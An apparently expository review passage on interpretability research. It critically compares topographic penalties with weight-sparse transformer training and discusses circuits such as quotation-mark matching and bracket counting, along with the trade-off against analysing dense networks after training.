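Ranka and colleagues describe the clusters at the highest penalty strength as 2.79 times as causally sufficient as random sets of the same size. The ordinary network is a fairer baseline. Its selected units already had 1.68 times the effect of random ones, because the test selects units that respond strongly, so the penalty raised the ratio by about two-thirds.

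The word "clusters" also overstates how close together the units were. The test chose units by their activity, not their position on the grid. At the highest penalty strength, the selected units were only about 6% closer together than random units, which would be 10.62 apart on average. The penalty may have concentrated the information about a class in fewer units, but these results give little reason to think that someone could find those units by looking at one area of the grid.

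Ranka and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 for 60 cases, which overstates the certainty of the result. These cases are 20 classes in each of three networks, and classes in the same network share most of their weights, so the cases are not independent. A test on the three networks gave a p-value of 0.082. In a smaller, four-layer transformer, trained once at each penalty strength, the ratio never exceeded 1.42.

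The penalty barely changed how selective single units were. Ranka and colleagues scored each unit from 0, for equal responses to all classes, to 1, for a response to only one class. The average was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 at its highest strength. They suggest that the penalty changes how groups of units work together, which scores for single units don't capture. Measures for single filters likewise don't show how filters combine. But because the selectivity score barely changed, someone who inspects the units one by one would probably find them no easier to label.

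A sparse autoencoder trained on one layer's outputs used 11% fewer active features when the network had been trained with the strongest penalty. Accuracy alone statistically accounted for 72% of the variation in the number of active features between networks, so the drop may partly reflect a weaker network. The feature counts are also hard to interpret because the paper describes an autoencoder limited to 32 active features at a time but reports averages above 1,100.

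Strong topographic penalties can also fail to produce the intended layout. *Similar Accuracy but Different Topographies under Cross-Entropy and Contrastive Learning* reports that networks lowered such a penalty by shrinking their weights instead of making neighbours alike, a loophole that first-layer penalties share. The paper also found less agreement between training runs when the constraint was stronger, so a reader could not rely on one network's map to understand another. Truong and Hasson found some gains in robustness from a similar penalty, but greater robustness does not necessarily make a network easier to read.

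### Sparse weights without a layout

The strongest evidence that training can make a whole network easier to understand comes from a method that ignores position. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept fell gradually during training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also applied this method to the weights that turn each token, a short piece of text, into numbers. These weights are a language model's closest counterpart to first-layer filters.

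They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. A circuit here is a set of units and the non-zero weights between them. To find each circuit, they removed as many units as possible while keeping the model's loss on the task below a fixed limit. They removed a unit by replacing its output with its average value.

At the same loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model of similar overall ability. Part of this difference arises because Gao and colleagues remove units and then count the non-zero weights between those that remain. Ten units that can each take input from ten others have 100 connections in a dense model, but about ten in a model with a tenth as many non-zero weights, if the zeros fall at random. Still, a person tracing the computation has fewer connections to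 follow.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections, so it can be described in full. One early unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The circuit is not fully isolated, because its main parts have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network. Removing the circuits' units severely harmed performance on the tasks, which shows that the tasks depended on them.

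Understanding a second circuit let the researchers predict the model's mistakes, which is a harder test. The model decides whether a Python list ends with one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, two brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 tokens average only 0.05. That is less than the 0.1 for a single bracket among ten tokens, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. It did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

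No spatial penalty on first-layer filters has led to a prediction of this kind about a whole image classifier. The closest case is the Pong network, where the connections from one input showed a weakness researchers already knew of.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser simplified its circuits but worsened its predictions. Both improved when they used a larger model with the same number of non-zero weights. They had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They explained three circuits, for tasks chosen because they looked simple, and each circuit took a researcher about a day.

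More complicated circuits remained only partly clear. The units for counting brackets had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and units that the description omits had another 1,217. In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) has since found circuits for all 106 Python concepts tested in an eight-layer sparse transformer. To separate each concept from its usual keyword, Wilam used prompts that contained the keyword without the corresponding code structure. Finding these circuits is useful, but explaining how they work is harder.

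### Building structure in or analysing the network afterwards

Researchers who build structure into a network argue that analysis after training can be misleading. The usual tools first translate a dense network's activity into simpler features, then look for circuits among those features. Gao and colleagues object that this hides complicated steps that nobody fully understands, so the circuits may partly reflect the translation rather than the network. Offert gives a similar warning about images synthesised with a preference for natural-looking pictures. In a network with few weights, a person can check each connection directly.

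The argument for analyzing a network after training is that people want to understand the networks they actually use. A sparse network trained from scratch may have circuits that don't exist in the dense one. Gao and colleagues themselves think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Using a penalty also means assuming that the right explanation is sparse or local. That assumption can fail even in the first layer, as in the two-pixel example from Haufe and colleagues, where the correct filter needed a weight far from the signal.

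Some direct analysis is possible in dense networks too. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an informal project of about 20 hours, compared the activity of single units in a dense language model across related prompts, then altered that activity to see how the model's answers changed. It concludes that sparsity helps but is not strictly necessary for answering limited causal questions. The project tested one model in a few settings, so it doesn't show whether the approach works more widely.

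The choice is partly a matter of degree, because training already pushes most networks somewhat towards structure. *Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization* cites earlier findings that L1, weight decay and pruning all make networks more modular, and argues that the resources connections require have the same effect in brains. Soligo and colleagues suggest a mild length penalty that would make later analysis easier without forcing the network into fully separate modules. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise presents sparse training as a complement to analysis of dense networks, and proposes either extracting sparse circuits from existing models or finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability.

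In a first attempt at extraction, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with simple maps called bridges that translate activity between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon. These results support the idea that the two models represent some things in matching ways, at least for simple tasks in a four-layer model.

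For most networks in use, analysis after training is more practical, since training a network to have the clearest circuits takes at least 100 times as much computation. The case for penalizing only the first layer is even weaker if the aim is to understand the whole network. People can already draw that layer's filters, blur them for display or compute their patterns without changing the network, and the tangle that kept readers from following the digit diagram was in the later layers. A penalty on those layers would be worth the lost accuracy only if it helped people predict what the network does. To test that, researchers could give one group a sparse network and another group a dense network of equal accuracy with the usual analysis tools, then ask both groups to predict which new inputs their network will get wrong.
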